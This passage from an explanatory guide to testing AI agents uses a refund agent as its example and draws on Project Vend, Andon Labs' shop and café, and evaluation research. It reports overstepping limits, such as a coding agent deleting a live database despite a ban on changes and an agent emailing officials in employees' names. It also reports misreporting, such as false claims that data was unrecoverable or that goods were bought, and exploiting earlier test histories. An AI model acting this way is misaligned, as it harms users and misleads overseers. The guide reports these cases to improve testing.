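| Selling below cost | Stock records now show what each item cost | Weeks at a loss became rare |
| Hasty prices and delivery dates | Claudius has to research both before replying | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waits |
| Too many discounts and free items | The CEO agent sets targets and reviews financial decisions | Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |

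Anthropic counts the required research among its most effective changes. It is a small fixed workflow inside an open-ended job, much like the sequences written out by the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed.

The CEO agent helped much less. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this partly to the CEO agent and Claudius running on the same model, which gave them the same blind spots. The merchandise agent did better, and Anthropic thinks a clear division of roles helped, since Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

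It's hard to tell how much each change contributed. The newer models, tools and procedures overlapped, and the employees buying from the shop also grew tired of haggling. Adding a required price check alone might not improve another shop as much.

Most of the remaining failures had little to do with stocking a fridge. Claudius and the CEO agent were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote on what to name the CEO agent, Claudius announced that an employee had become the company's chief executive. An agent that could only sell listed items at listed prices would have had no chance to make these mistakes.

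Anthropic also handed control to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to test the setups from both phases, and the reporters found ways to get free goods. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) says the newsroom's agent "was quickly manipulated".

### From a fridge to a shop and a café

Andon Labs went on to run more machines and then larger businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven vending machines, more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in sales. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson thought people could hardly run the vending business better than the agents did. Petersson also said that the agents do better in simpler operations, and that the company's shop and café were messier than its vending machines.

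Simple requests can become hard for an agent to handle when many arrive at once, as a test at *Fortune* magazine showed. About 25 editors and reporters asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But as dozens of requests came in together, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. A refund agent could avoid this problem if its harness gave each customer a separate run with its own order record.

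Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna far more freedom at Andon Market, its San Francisco shop. The company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that by August the shop had made sales but no profit.

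Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna issued warnings and arranged training but took no action on the worker's contract. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and judge whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Petersson said a human manager would probably have acted much sooner.

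In the dismissal, a person noticed the problem, told the agent where to look and approved the result, so the shop's record partly reflects human help. Two months earlier, Lichtenberg had described Andon Labs' businesses as having no human decision-makers, and the dismissal shows why such descriptions need checking. Andon Labs also employs the workers itself and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's income depends on the agent's judgement alone.

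The company's café in Stockholm had more trouble with supplies. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that Andon Labs told the agent, Mona, to try to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details by itself and ask for any new tools it needed. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for serving food and advertised for staff. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café, and on some days it missed the bakeries' order deadlines.

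Mona placed other orders that didn't suit the café. It bought 120 eggs even though the café had no stove, according to Andon Labs' own account, which Willison (2026) quotes. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff said the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to replace the fresh ones in sandwiches.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* adds that Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery. A rule in the ordering tool could combine orders to the same supplier, just as the refund tool can enforce a $100 limit. A rule against buying eggs for a kitchen that can't cook them would be harder to write, because someone would have to anticipate the mistake.

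Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees. A bad stock order mostly harms the business itself, but these emails misled outsiders who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

### A deleted database and unwanted emails

An agent with access to live systems can cause a serious loss with one mistake. Stein notes that agents in production have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

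In a case that became widely known in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and had told it to make no further changes without permission. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the application's live database anyway and then wrongly said that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change any code.

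Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction, whereas separating the databases narrows the agent's access and leaves its task as broad as before.

The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage launched in April 2025, is even more open-ended. Several models, each with its own computer, share a chat and work on goals set by the operators, such as raising money for charity. In December 2025, when the goal was to perform random acts of kindness, an agent sent a thank-you email to the programmer Rob Pike, who published it with a furious response. The agent had arguably done what its operators asked. They had left it to decide what counted as kind, and it had no way to check whether a stranger would welcome the email.

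### Why these records do not give a clean comparison

These cases don't establish that narrow agents work and open-ended ones don't, partly because the jobs differ so much in difficulty. A company can tell within minutes whether a refund was right, while a shop can take months to show a profit, and many new shops with human managers never do. Nobody ran Andon Market with a human manager and the same $100,000, so we can't say how much of its poor result is due to Luna.

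Petersson's ranking of vending machines above the café and the shop comes closer to a fair comparison because one company built all three, but the three still differed in several ways. The vending agents had been in use for about a year, with repeated repairs, while the café and the shop were new. The latter two also involved staff, city officials and a kitchen.

The users differed as well. Anthropic's employees and the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters set out to trick the shopkeeper, while an employee using a company's internal agent usually wants it to work. An open-ended agent's failures under attack may therefore not mean it is worse than a narrow agent that nobody has attacked.

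Unreliable projects also tend to disappear before anyone surveys them. Suppose companies start 100 narrow projects and 100 open-ended ones, and release only agents that succeed at least 95% of the time. If 60 narrow agents and 10 open-ended ones reach that standard, a survey of released agents will find high reliability in both groups. It will miss the 40 narrow and 90 open-ended projects that failed.

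The same problem affects the finding that 16 of 20 teams used fixed workflows. If companies had started 80 projects with fixed workflows and 20 without, one in five of each kind would have survived, and the workflow would have made no difference to survival. Pan and colleagues' data on prototypes can't settle this, because teams may tighten the limits before release, or the freer prototypes may never be released. Some of the prototypes were research projects that nobody meant to release.

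Survivorship bias also skews opinions about agents. Of the practitioners who had compared their agent with other software or with human work, 83% preferred the agent. But all of them had an agent in production or a pilot, and a team that found its agent worse than the old method would probably have dropped it.

Few operators publish how often their agents fail. Pan and colleagues report no failure rates, and the accounts of Project Vend and the café mostly describe incidents. An incident shows that a failure is possible, but estimating how often it happens requires knowing how many requests the agent handled in total. Mona's order of 6,000 napkins might be one mistake among 20 orders or among 2,000. Odd failures also attract more attention than dull ones. A refund agent that pays the wrong amount to 2% of customers may cost more than a café's surplus napkins, but newspapers are unlikely to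 report it.

A shop could get a clearer answer for its own work by randomly assigning each of 2,000 past refund requests to one of two agents running on the same model. One agent would have the three refund tools, and the other would have a browser logged in to the shop's whole administration system. Both would work on a copy of the shop's data, so a wrong refund would cost nothing. If the second agent made more errors, the shop could attribute the difference to the wider access, because the model and the mix of requests would be the same.

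## Deciding in advance what counts as failure

A shop comparing two refund agents on 2,000 past requests should write down what counts as an error before it sees any results. Otherwise, a tester who finds that the agent refunded a kettle on day 31 of a 30-day return period may decide that this was good service, then judge the next version by a different standard.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an agent's specification as a set of goals, hard and soft constraints, and budgets for things such as time and money. The agent must never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one when the benefit is large enough. The agent also needs ways for a person to approve its actions or take over.

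### Criteria for the refund agent

The shop could write its criteria like this:

- Required outcome: if the policy allows a refund of up to $100, the payment records show exactly one refund of the correct amount to the original card. If the policy rules out a refund, the records show no payment and the customer gets the correct reason.
- Never allowed: opening an order before confirming the customer's identity, paying more than the customer paid, paying to another card, refunding more than $100 on one order in one or several payments, or revealing another customer's details.
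- Limits: at most 12 tool calls, three minutes and 30 cents of computing per request.
- Handover: the agent passes the case to a person if the refund would exceed $100, the records contradict each other or the customer disputes the policy.
- Stopping: the agent makes no more tool calls and alerts a person if it reaches a limit, if the same call fails three times, or if a payment request returns no clear answer.

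The last condition is there because a payment request that times out may still have gone through, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

A handover is a success in the listed cases and a failure in all others. If the shop counted every handover as a success, an agent that passed all its work to staff would get a perfect score. Requests outside the agent's job also need a rule. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software. If a user asks it for treatment advice, it should refuse or redirect, and answering is a failure even if the advice is correct.

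Breaking a rule is a failure even when no harm follows. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline agent skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real account holder, but someone who had guessed the reference could have got into the account the same way. The criteria should also prevent correct behaviour from being counted as failure. When Rabanser and colleagues had a model look for violations, they told it that refusing a cancellation is correct if the policy forbids it, and that showing customers their own data is not a privacy breach.

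The instructions have to include every rule the agent can fail on. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a coding task whose tests required exact log messages that were missing from the instructions, so a correct solution failed.

Some failures can't be detected from a single run, including two of Zhou's six risk categories, bias and instability after an update. For example, the agent might accept late returns more often from customers who write fluent English, with a defensible reason each time. To catch this, the shop needs a criterion for groups of runs, such as equal approval rates on requests that differ only in how the customer writes.

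### How many failures the shop can afford

Suppose that each request the agent handles correctly saves the shop $4 in staff time, and each failure costs it $60. If the agent fails on a share *p* of requests, the average gain per request in dollars is:

4(1 − p) − 60p = 4 − 64p

The gain is positive only if *p* is below 4/64, or 6.25%. In general, an agent breaks even at a failure rate of s / (s + c), where *s* is the saving from a success and *c* is the cost of a failure.

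At a failure rate of 6.25%, the shop gains nothing, so its target should be lower. It earns $2.08 per request at 3% and $3.36 at 1%.

The same calculation shows which requests the agent should hand over to a clerk. If a handover costs 50 cents because the clerk has to read the conversation first, the agent should keep a request only when its chance of failure is below about 7%. Suppose the agent fails on 3% of all requests but on 20% of those involving gift cards. The shop then loses an average of $8.80 on each gift-card request the agent keeps, even though the agent is profitable overall.

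The $4 is fairly easy to estimate from wages. The $60 is harder, because it includes the wrong payment, the time spent correcting it and the customers who never return. If the true figure is $120, the break-even rate falls to 3.2%, so it is safer to start from a high estimate. The errors that clerks already make raise the break-even rate. If clerks fail on 2% of requests at $60 each, their errors cost $1.20 per request, and the agent breaks even at 8.1%.

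### Severe failures need their own limit

An average cost of $60 could mean that 99 failures in 100 cost $20 each and the other one costs $4,020. Expensive failures like that one affect the calculation most, but a test is most likely to miss them because they are rare. A test that included none of them would put the average at $20 and the break-even rate at 16.7%.

In an average, small savings can also offset serious harm to someone else. If the agent gives a customer's new address to an abusive former partner, saving $4 on each of a thousand other requests doesn't compensate that customer.

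Rabanser and colleagues propose a score that takes severity into account. Each run that breaks a rule gets a weight for its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. S_comp is the share of runs with no violation, and S_harm is one minus the average weight of the runs that have one. The combined score is:

1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm)

Suppose 1,000 runs of the refund agent include 16 with low-severity violations, 3 with medium and 1 with high. S_comp is 980/1,000, or 0.98. The severity weights add up to 16 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 6.5, an average of 0.325 over the 20 runs with violations, so S_harm is 1 − 0.325 = 0.675. The score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.325 = 0.9935.

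The score of 0.9935 doesn't show that one of the runs was severe. An agent with 26 low violations and nothing worse would get the same score, because the weights count one high violation as four low ones.

Rabanser and colleagues recognise the danger of averaging, so they keep this score out of their overall reliability figure and treat any decline in it as a separate hard constraint. But the score is also an average, so the shop should look at the number of violations in each class too.

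The definitions of the severity classes also need checking. In the paper's tests, a model rated each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions described 6 to 8 as high severity and gave exposure of personal data as an example, but the score applies the medium weight to ratings above 5.5 and up to 8. A typical privacy breach therefore counts half as much as a deleted database.

The shop could set a limit for each class instead:

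| Severity | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Correct refund, but the reply gives the wrong arrival date | 3% of requests |
| Medium | Refusing an eligible customer, or paying $40 against the policy | 1% of requests |
| High | Paying a stranger's card, or revealing another customer's details | None in testing, and a block in the tools' code |

A test with no high-severity failures can't prove that their rate is zero, so the last row also requires a block in code. The payment tool can reject any card except the original one, and the order tool can return only the logged-in customer's records.

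### Targets in aviation and industrial safety

Aviation regulators also set limits by class. They grade failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and require more serious failures to be rarer. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For industrial equipment, the standard IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels. Rabanser and colleagues give the target for the strictest level, SIL 4, as a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000.

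At 1,000 requests a day, the refund agent's break-even rate of 6.25% would allow about 62 failures a day, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 would allow one every 100 days. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because flight hours and refund requests are different units and the industrial figure covers only dangerous failures. A shop has no reason to apply that standard to wrong arrival dates, but it might want something close to it for payments to strangers.

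A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate the aviation target by flying an aircraft until it fails. Engineers also rely on the design, including backup systems and software that behaves predictably. Rabanser and colleagues note that flight-critical software has to give the same result every time. Language models don't always do this, so the shop's strictest limits belong in the ordinary code around the model.

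### Lists of failure types

Pass-or-fail criteria don't show what kind of mistake an agent made, so several research groups have published lists of failure types, or taxonomies.

One of the best-known lists of failure types is MAST (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which covers teams of agents. Its 14 types fall into three groups: poor specification or design, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking or stopping at the wrong time. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first error from which a run never recovers and assigns it one of nine causes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) derives 65 types from 397 failures in research papers and 1,196 reported on GitHub. Shi and colleagues used 12 types to classify leading models' failures on hard benchmark tasks.

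The list from Barke and colleagues is the easiest to apply to a refund agent, because they tried it on the simulated shop in *τ-bench*. They ran 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o, now an old model, and sorted the 39 failures:

| Cause | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent lacked information about what the customer wanted | 13 |
| It broke an instruction or departed from its plan | 8 |
| It misread the result of a tool call | 8 |
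| It misunderstood the customer's goal and made the wrong plan | 6 |
| It had no tool for the request | 2 |
| It invented or left out information | 1 |
| A system failed | 1 |

None of the 39 runs failed because of an invalid tool call. Based on the largest group, the shop could add another criterion that the agent must ask a question before acting on an ambiguous request.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen also record what was responsible for each failure. A tool call can fail because the agent invented an order number, because the payment service is down, or because the service returned garbled data that the agent didn't check. The customer gets no refund in any of these cases, so the shop should count them all as failures and record the cause separately. About 48% of the GitHub failures came from something other than the agent's behaviour. The share in use may differ, since developers may notice and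 report a broken connection more readily than a bad plan.

By their count, 63% of the GitHub failures and 67% of the failures from papers were of types that MAST doesn't include. MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate, but those distinctions matter little to a shop with one refund agent.

### How reliably people and models sort failures

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

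| List | Types | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | 14 | 0.88 |
| Barke and colleagues | 9 | 0.89 |
| Li, Bahsoon and Chen | 65 | 0.65 for GitHub, 0.72 for papers |
| Shi and colleagues | 12 | 0.66 |

These figures can't be used to rank the lists, because different people sorted different failures for each one. The 0.89 comes from only 30 runs. Shi and colleagues had just 12 types, yet agreement on six of them was below 0.5, and they reported those six together as "Others".

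How closely people agree on the cause of a failure depends on the kind of task. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people marked the step that caused each failure. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120 steps. A refund is a short customer-service task, so the shop can expect agreement closer to 0.91.

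Clear definitions also help. Li, Bahsoon and Chen measured a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot, then rewrote the definitions and the rules for borderline cases before reaching the figures in the table.

Models are less reliable at this than people. Shi and colleagues calibrated a model against human labels and used it to sort 6,028 runs. Its kappa was 0.51. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that models can disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same material and definitions. Models also often fail to find the step where a run went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), GPT-5.5 picked the exact step in 21.9% of failed software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%.

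Even tests of this skill can mislead. *ReCast* (2026) describes a large benchmark, Who&When Pro, which consists of 12,326 failed runs. Its developers made each one by inserting an error into a successful run, so they know the true cause of each failure. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that can reveal the inserted error, so a high score may not carry over to failures that agents produce on their own.

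*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) gives the most detailed warning, though it studied mathematics problems rather than agents. A model sorted the failures of 12 models, including its own, by type. Half of the failures fitted more than one type, but the program recorded only the first match. Swapping the order in which the program checked two of the types changed the most common type for 11 of the 12 models. Across all possible orders, one type's share of the failures ranged from 26% to 76%.

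Beesetty then asked native speakers of the languages in the test to judge 179 of the answers. The model agreed with them almost perfectly on whether an answer was right (kappa 0.93), but only slightly on whether a wrong answer belonged to that one type (kappa 0.09). A second group of speakers agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.66. When the model received the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Most of the gap had come from the model's original instructions, which used a different definition, example and form of question.

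The shop should therefore allow a failed run to be assigned more than one failure type, and trust a model to sort failures only after comparing its results with people's. Two employees could each sort the same 50 failed refunds and rewrite the definitions wherever they disagree. Barke and colleagues needed about 20 minutes for each retail run, and at that pace the sorting would take each employee around 17 hours.

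## Building the test suite

Many companies change their agents without being sure that the changes help. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies around the start of 2026 and asked how confident they were that each update improved the product. Of these, 63% had low confidence, 7% had none and 26% had high confidence. Only three had a structured set of tests that ran automatically. All 27 had ties to one startup accelerator, and another 23 invited companies didn't answer, so the percentages may not hold for other firms.

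### Collecting the first tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A small number is enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects. The shop will notice if a fix raises the refund agent's score from 15 of 30 tasks to 24, but it would need far more trials to detect an improvement from 95% to 96%.

A shop whose agent isn't in use yet can build test cases from clerks' past mistakes, complaints about past refunds, and the checks its developers already do by hand. It should start with the failures that hurt customers most.

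In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) advise waiting longer. They think developers should first build a coding agent good enough for their own daily work, and write tests only once they have working behavior to protect. That suits a coding agent, because its developers use it all day and notice its mistakes. The refund agent's developers rarely use it as customers, and the shop has already written its failure criteria, so the shop has good reason to start writing tests early.

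Their way of choosing a test works for either kind of agent. The developer takes one recent mistake, finds the action that went wrong and writes a test for that action. For example, a test might check whether the refund agent asks which order a customer means before it pays. When such a test fails, the developer knows what to fix, which a drop in an overall score wouldn't show.

People who know a job well often leave out rules that seem obvious to them when they describe it. Lu and colleagues built 94 tasks with seven companies, spending about a month with each and meeting at least weekly. One company first said it needed to convert Word documents into a structured data format. Through the meetings, the researchers learned that the work also involved identifying the phases of a clinical trial, extracting the rules that triggered each form, matching items to fields and checking constraints.

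Where they could, Lu and colleagues took the correct answers from real business decisions. In a recruitment task, the answer was the list of candidates the company had chosen to interview. The shop could do something similar by going through past refunds with its clerks and asking them to explain each decision.

### Writing a task and its reference solution

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would agree on which trials passed. By that standard, "handle the complaint properly" is too vague and would need to be replaced with something like "exactly one $40 refund to the original card."

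For refunds, the starting state has to include the date. If the kettle task uses the real date, a kettle delivered nine days before the task was written will be past the 30-day limit after another 22 days, and the refund the task requires will then break the policy.

The shop should also write a reference solution, a known answer that passes every grader. For the kettle, it could be a short script that looks up the order, reads the policy, pays $40 and sends a reply. Running the script proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept a correct result. If a strong agent later fails 100 out of 100 trials, the task is probably broken, for example because its answer key is wrong.

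### Cases where the agent should not act

Anthropic learned to test both sides of a decision when it added web search to Claude. Testing only questions that needed a search could have produced a model that searched for almost everything, so the team also included questions the model should answer from memory.

The refund agent has the same problem. If 25 of 30 tasks call for a refund, an agent that pays every request scores 83%. If 15 do, it scores 50%. The shop's first suite could therefore have 15 tasks in which the agent should pay what the customer asks, and 15 in which it should refuse, stop or pass the case on. Some of them might look like this:

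| Request | Starting state | Required end state |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for a cracked kettle | $40 kettle, delivered 9 days ago | One $40 refund to the original card |
| Refund for a cracked kettle | $40 kettle, delivered 31 days ago | No payment, and the reply gives the 30-day limit |
| Refund for a leaking coffee machine | $250 machine, delivered 9 days ago | No payment, and a person has the case |
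| Refund for "my order" | A $40 kettle and a $60 toaster on separate orders; the customer means the toaster | One $60 refund, for the toaster |
| Refund for one item, then for a second | A $60 toaster and a $70 lamp on one order | One $60 refund, and a person has the second request |
| Refund for an item already refunded | $40 refund paid yesterday | No new payment |
| Refund for a neighbour's order | The order belongs to another customer | No payment, and no details from that order in the reply |
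| Refund for a cracked kettle | The payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives | One $40 refund, and a person has an alert |

Agents also need practice at refusing impossible requests. Some of the purchasing problems in *AlphaEval* had no solution that met every constraint, and in most responses the agents invented one instead of saying that none existed.

The last row of the table tests what happens when a tool fails. Developers seldom write such tests. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover security, speed, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those are about security.

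Real requests are unlikely to be split so evenly, so the average pass rate on a balanced suite is a poor forecast of performance in use. The shop should report separate pass rates for tasks where the agent should pay and tasks where it shouldn't. To forecast performance, it should weight each rate by that group's share of real requests.

Huo and colleagues also note that there is no accepted standard for deciding when a test suite covers enough. Developers of ordinary programs can measure the share of the code that their tests run, but this measure misses much of an agent's behaviour, which comes from the model. The shop can at least check its tasks against the 40 combinations of return reason, payment method, date and amount that it listed earlier. With 30 tasks, some combinations will have none, and the shop can start by adding tasks for those that are most common or where mistakes would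 cost the most.

### A clean start and the production harness

Restoring the starting state before each trial also keeps the agent from learning from earlier ones. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier trials. Leftovers from earlier trials can also lower scores. If a test machine runs short of memory, several trials may fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. Besides resetting the order and payment records, the shop should empty the outgoing mail and erase anything stored in the agent's memory.

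The agent under test should also have the same harness as the one customers will use. Lu and colleagues measured how much the harness matters by running six models in four commercial ones, in 14 combinations. The tasks ranged from screening CVs to calculating visit dates for clinical trials. These are the average scores, out of 100, for the two models that they tried in at least three harnesses with published results for each:

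| Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 64.41 | 39.47 |
| Cursor | 61.85 | not tested |
| GitHub Copilot | 61.31 | 54.91 |
| Codex | 53.45 | 47.59 |

The 64.41 was the best score of all 14 combinations. Many tasks gave partial credit and each of the six fields counted equally, so the score isn't the share of tasks solved. Opus 4.6 scored 11 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because three runs of the best combination had a standard deviation of 1.83 points. Claude Code was the best harness for Opus 4.6 but the worst for GPT-5.2, so a team that compares models in one harness may pick the wrong model for another.

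Scores differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. Moving Opus 4.6 from Claude Code to Codex lowered its score by 24 points in finance but by less than 5 in purchasing, recruitment and technology research. No combination scored above 39 in recruitment, while the best reached 88 in purchasing. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher. A shop would still need its own tasks to learn how well an agent handles refunds.

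Matching the production harness means keeping the same model version, instructions, tool descriptions, time limits and rules for shortening the history. The shop should change only the systems behind the tools, so that a refund request goes to a test ledger instead of the bank.

### Capability and regression suites

Anthropic separates capability suites from regression suites. A capability suite contains tasks the agent struggles with, so its pass rate starts low and gives developers something to improve. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a drop suggests that a change has broken something.

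Tasks move from the first suite to the second as the agent improves. Suppose the refund agent passes 6 of 20 trials on a task in which the customer paid partly with a gift card. The developers give it a tool that shows how the customer split the payment, and it then passes all 20. The shop could move the task to the regression suite once two versions in a row have passed every trial. From then on, the shop would see the agent fail this task if a later change, perhaps to the instructions about late returns, broke its handling of gift cards.

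A single failure in the regression suite doesn't prove that the agent has got worse. If the agent has a 99% chance of passing each of 30 tasks, it will fail at least one in 26% of runs. Mullen and Gunderman therefore advise against blocking a change because of one run. They run tests in batches and track the overall pass rate. The shop should still investigate any payment to a stranger's card, even if it happens only once.

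A capability suite can also include tasks that no current model handles well. Anthropic often builds features that depend on what models may be able to do in a few months, and running the suite on a new model quickly shows which of those features now work. The shop might add tasks that require the agent to judge from a photograph whether a customer dropped the kettle.

A suite is saturated when the agent passes every solvable task. It can still show that the agent has got worse, but it can't show improvement or distinguish between two good agents. An agent that fails one request in 100 will pass all 30 tasks 74% of the time, and an agent that fails one in 1,000 will do so 97% of the time. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence of which agent the shop has, even though one fails ten times as often as the other.

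Saturation can also hide a model's improvement. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed with Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-attempt coding tests missed the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built tests in which the model worked as an agent. Standards may also rise. Several of the companies that worked with Lu and colleagues asked for better results as agents improved, so the researchers had to revise the scoring.

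### Simulated customers

Many refund tasks need a customer who can answer questions. Testers usually have a second language model play the customer, with instructions such as "your kettle arrived cracked, and you don't remember the order number". This simulated user is cheap and available at any hour, and *τ-bench* uses one.

Simulated users tend to be easier to serve than people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks from *τ-bench*, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

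The people wrote shorter and less polite messages than the simulators did. Short messages made up 29% of the people's turns and 1% of those from the simulator GPT-4o, while polite messages made up 15% and 49%, respectively. A person might give only a first name and ask about a return, while a simulator would give a full name, email address, order number and date. People also complained when the agent got something wrong, whereas simulators more often suggested another approach. A refund agent that never asks for a missing order number could therefore do well with simulated customers but fail with real ones.

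User simulators are hard to improve. Outside OpenAI's GPT family, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions using what they had learned about people, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Agents succeeded less often with models trained to imitate users than with people, which the researchers attributed to the models' difficulty following complex role instructions.

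The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A shop that switches simulators between two tests could mistake this difference for an improvement in its agent.

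Seshadri and colleagues then tried 18 of the tasks with people. With US participants, the agent succeeded only 39% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of five simulated runs, and 31% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five. Some of the gap between 0% and 31% may be luck, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. There were also only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

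The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 12 percentage points for the first group and 20 for the second. Seshadri and colleagues used an old model as the agent, so the gap may differ today, but a shop can't measure it by testing only with simulated customers.

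Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the same agent still performs best. The participants in both studies were following written instructions, so even they may have behaved differently from real customers with a broken kettle and their own money at stake. The shop could make its simulator more realistic by starting each conversation with a real customer's first message, with personal details removed.

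### Turning recorded runs into tests

Once an agent is running, developers can turn each failure into a new test task. Running the agent again often doesn't reproduce the failure, because the model may respond differently and the data it uses, such as order records, may have changed. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records a run so that developers can replay it with part of the code changed.

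*Chronicle* saves the input and output at each boundary, which is any point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides what to do next. In a full replay, every boundary returns its saved output, which reproduces the run without calling the model. In a cut-point replay, the developer runs some boundaries live with new code and uses the saved outputs for the rest.

One of their recorded failures is a refund whose amount came from the order number. Suppose the model asked to refund $4,821 on order 4821, the tool paid it, and the shop has since added a $100 limit to the tool. The test would work like this:

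1. The recording supplies the model's original request for $4,821.
2. The new refund tool runs live and receives that request.
3. The test passes if the tool refuses to pay.

With the old tool, the test fails. If the developer also replayed the tool's recorded output, the fixed code would never run, and the test would still report the original payment.

Chawla and Koul tried this on six recorded failures. In all six, the cut-point tests rejected the faulty code and accepted both the fix and harmless edits. Tests that replayed every boundary rejected all three versions each time.

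They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as altering a comparison or a threshold, to see which the tests would detect. The cut-point tests detected 51. Another 110 made no difference to the recorded case, and the remaining 31 changed only details that the tests did not check, such as a status label. None of the undetected changes let the original unsafe action through.

The 110 changes illustrate that each recorded test covers only one input. The $100 limit would stop the $4,821 refund, but if the agent made the same mistake on order 84, it could still pay $84 for a $40 kettle. The shop should therefore write more tasks around each recorded failure, including some with low order numbers.

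The evidence for *Chronicle* is also thin. It consists of six failures of three steps each, and a fixed program stood in for the model. Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, fixes and tests together. Their results show that the mechanism works, but not how many faults it would catch in a real agent.

A test that replays the model's recorded output has a more basic limit. It checks how the tool handles a bad request, but not whether the model would make that request again. To test a change to the model or its instructions, the shop has to run the model live several times from the same starting state. The recorded test is still worth keeping for changes to the tools, because it costs almost nothing to run.

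Recordings can contain customers' names, addresses and payment details. *Chronicle* removes sensitive values before saving a run, and a shop that builds its own recorder should do the same. The live part of a replay can issue real refunds unless the refund tool is connected to a test account.

### Sealing the test environment

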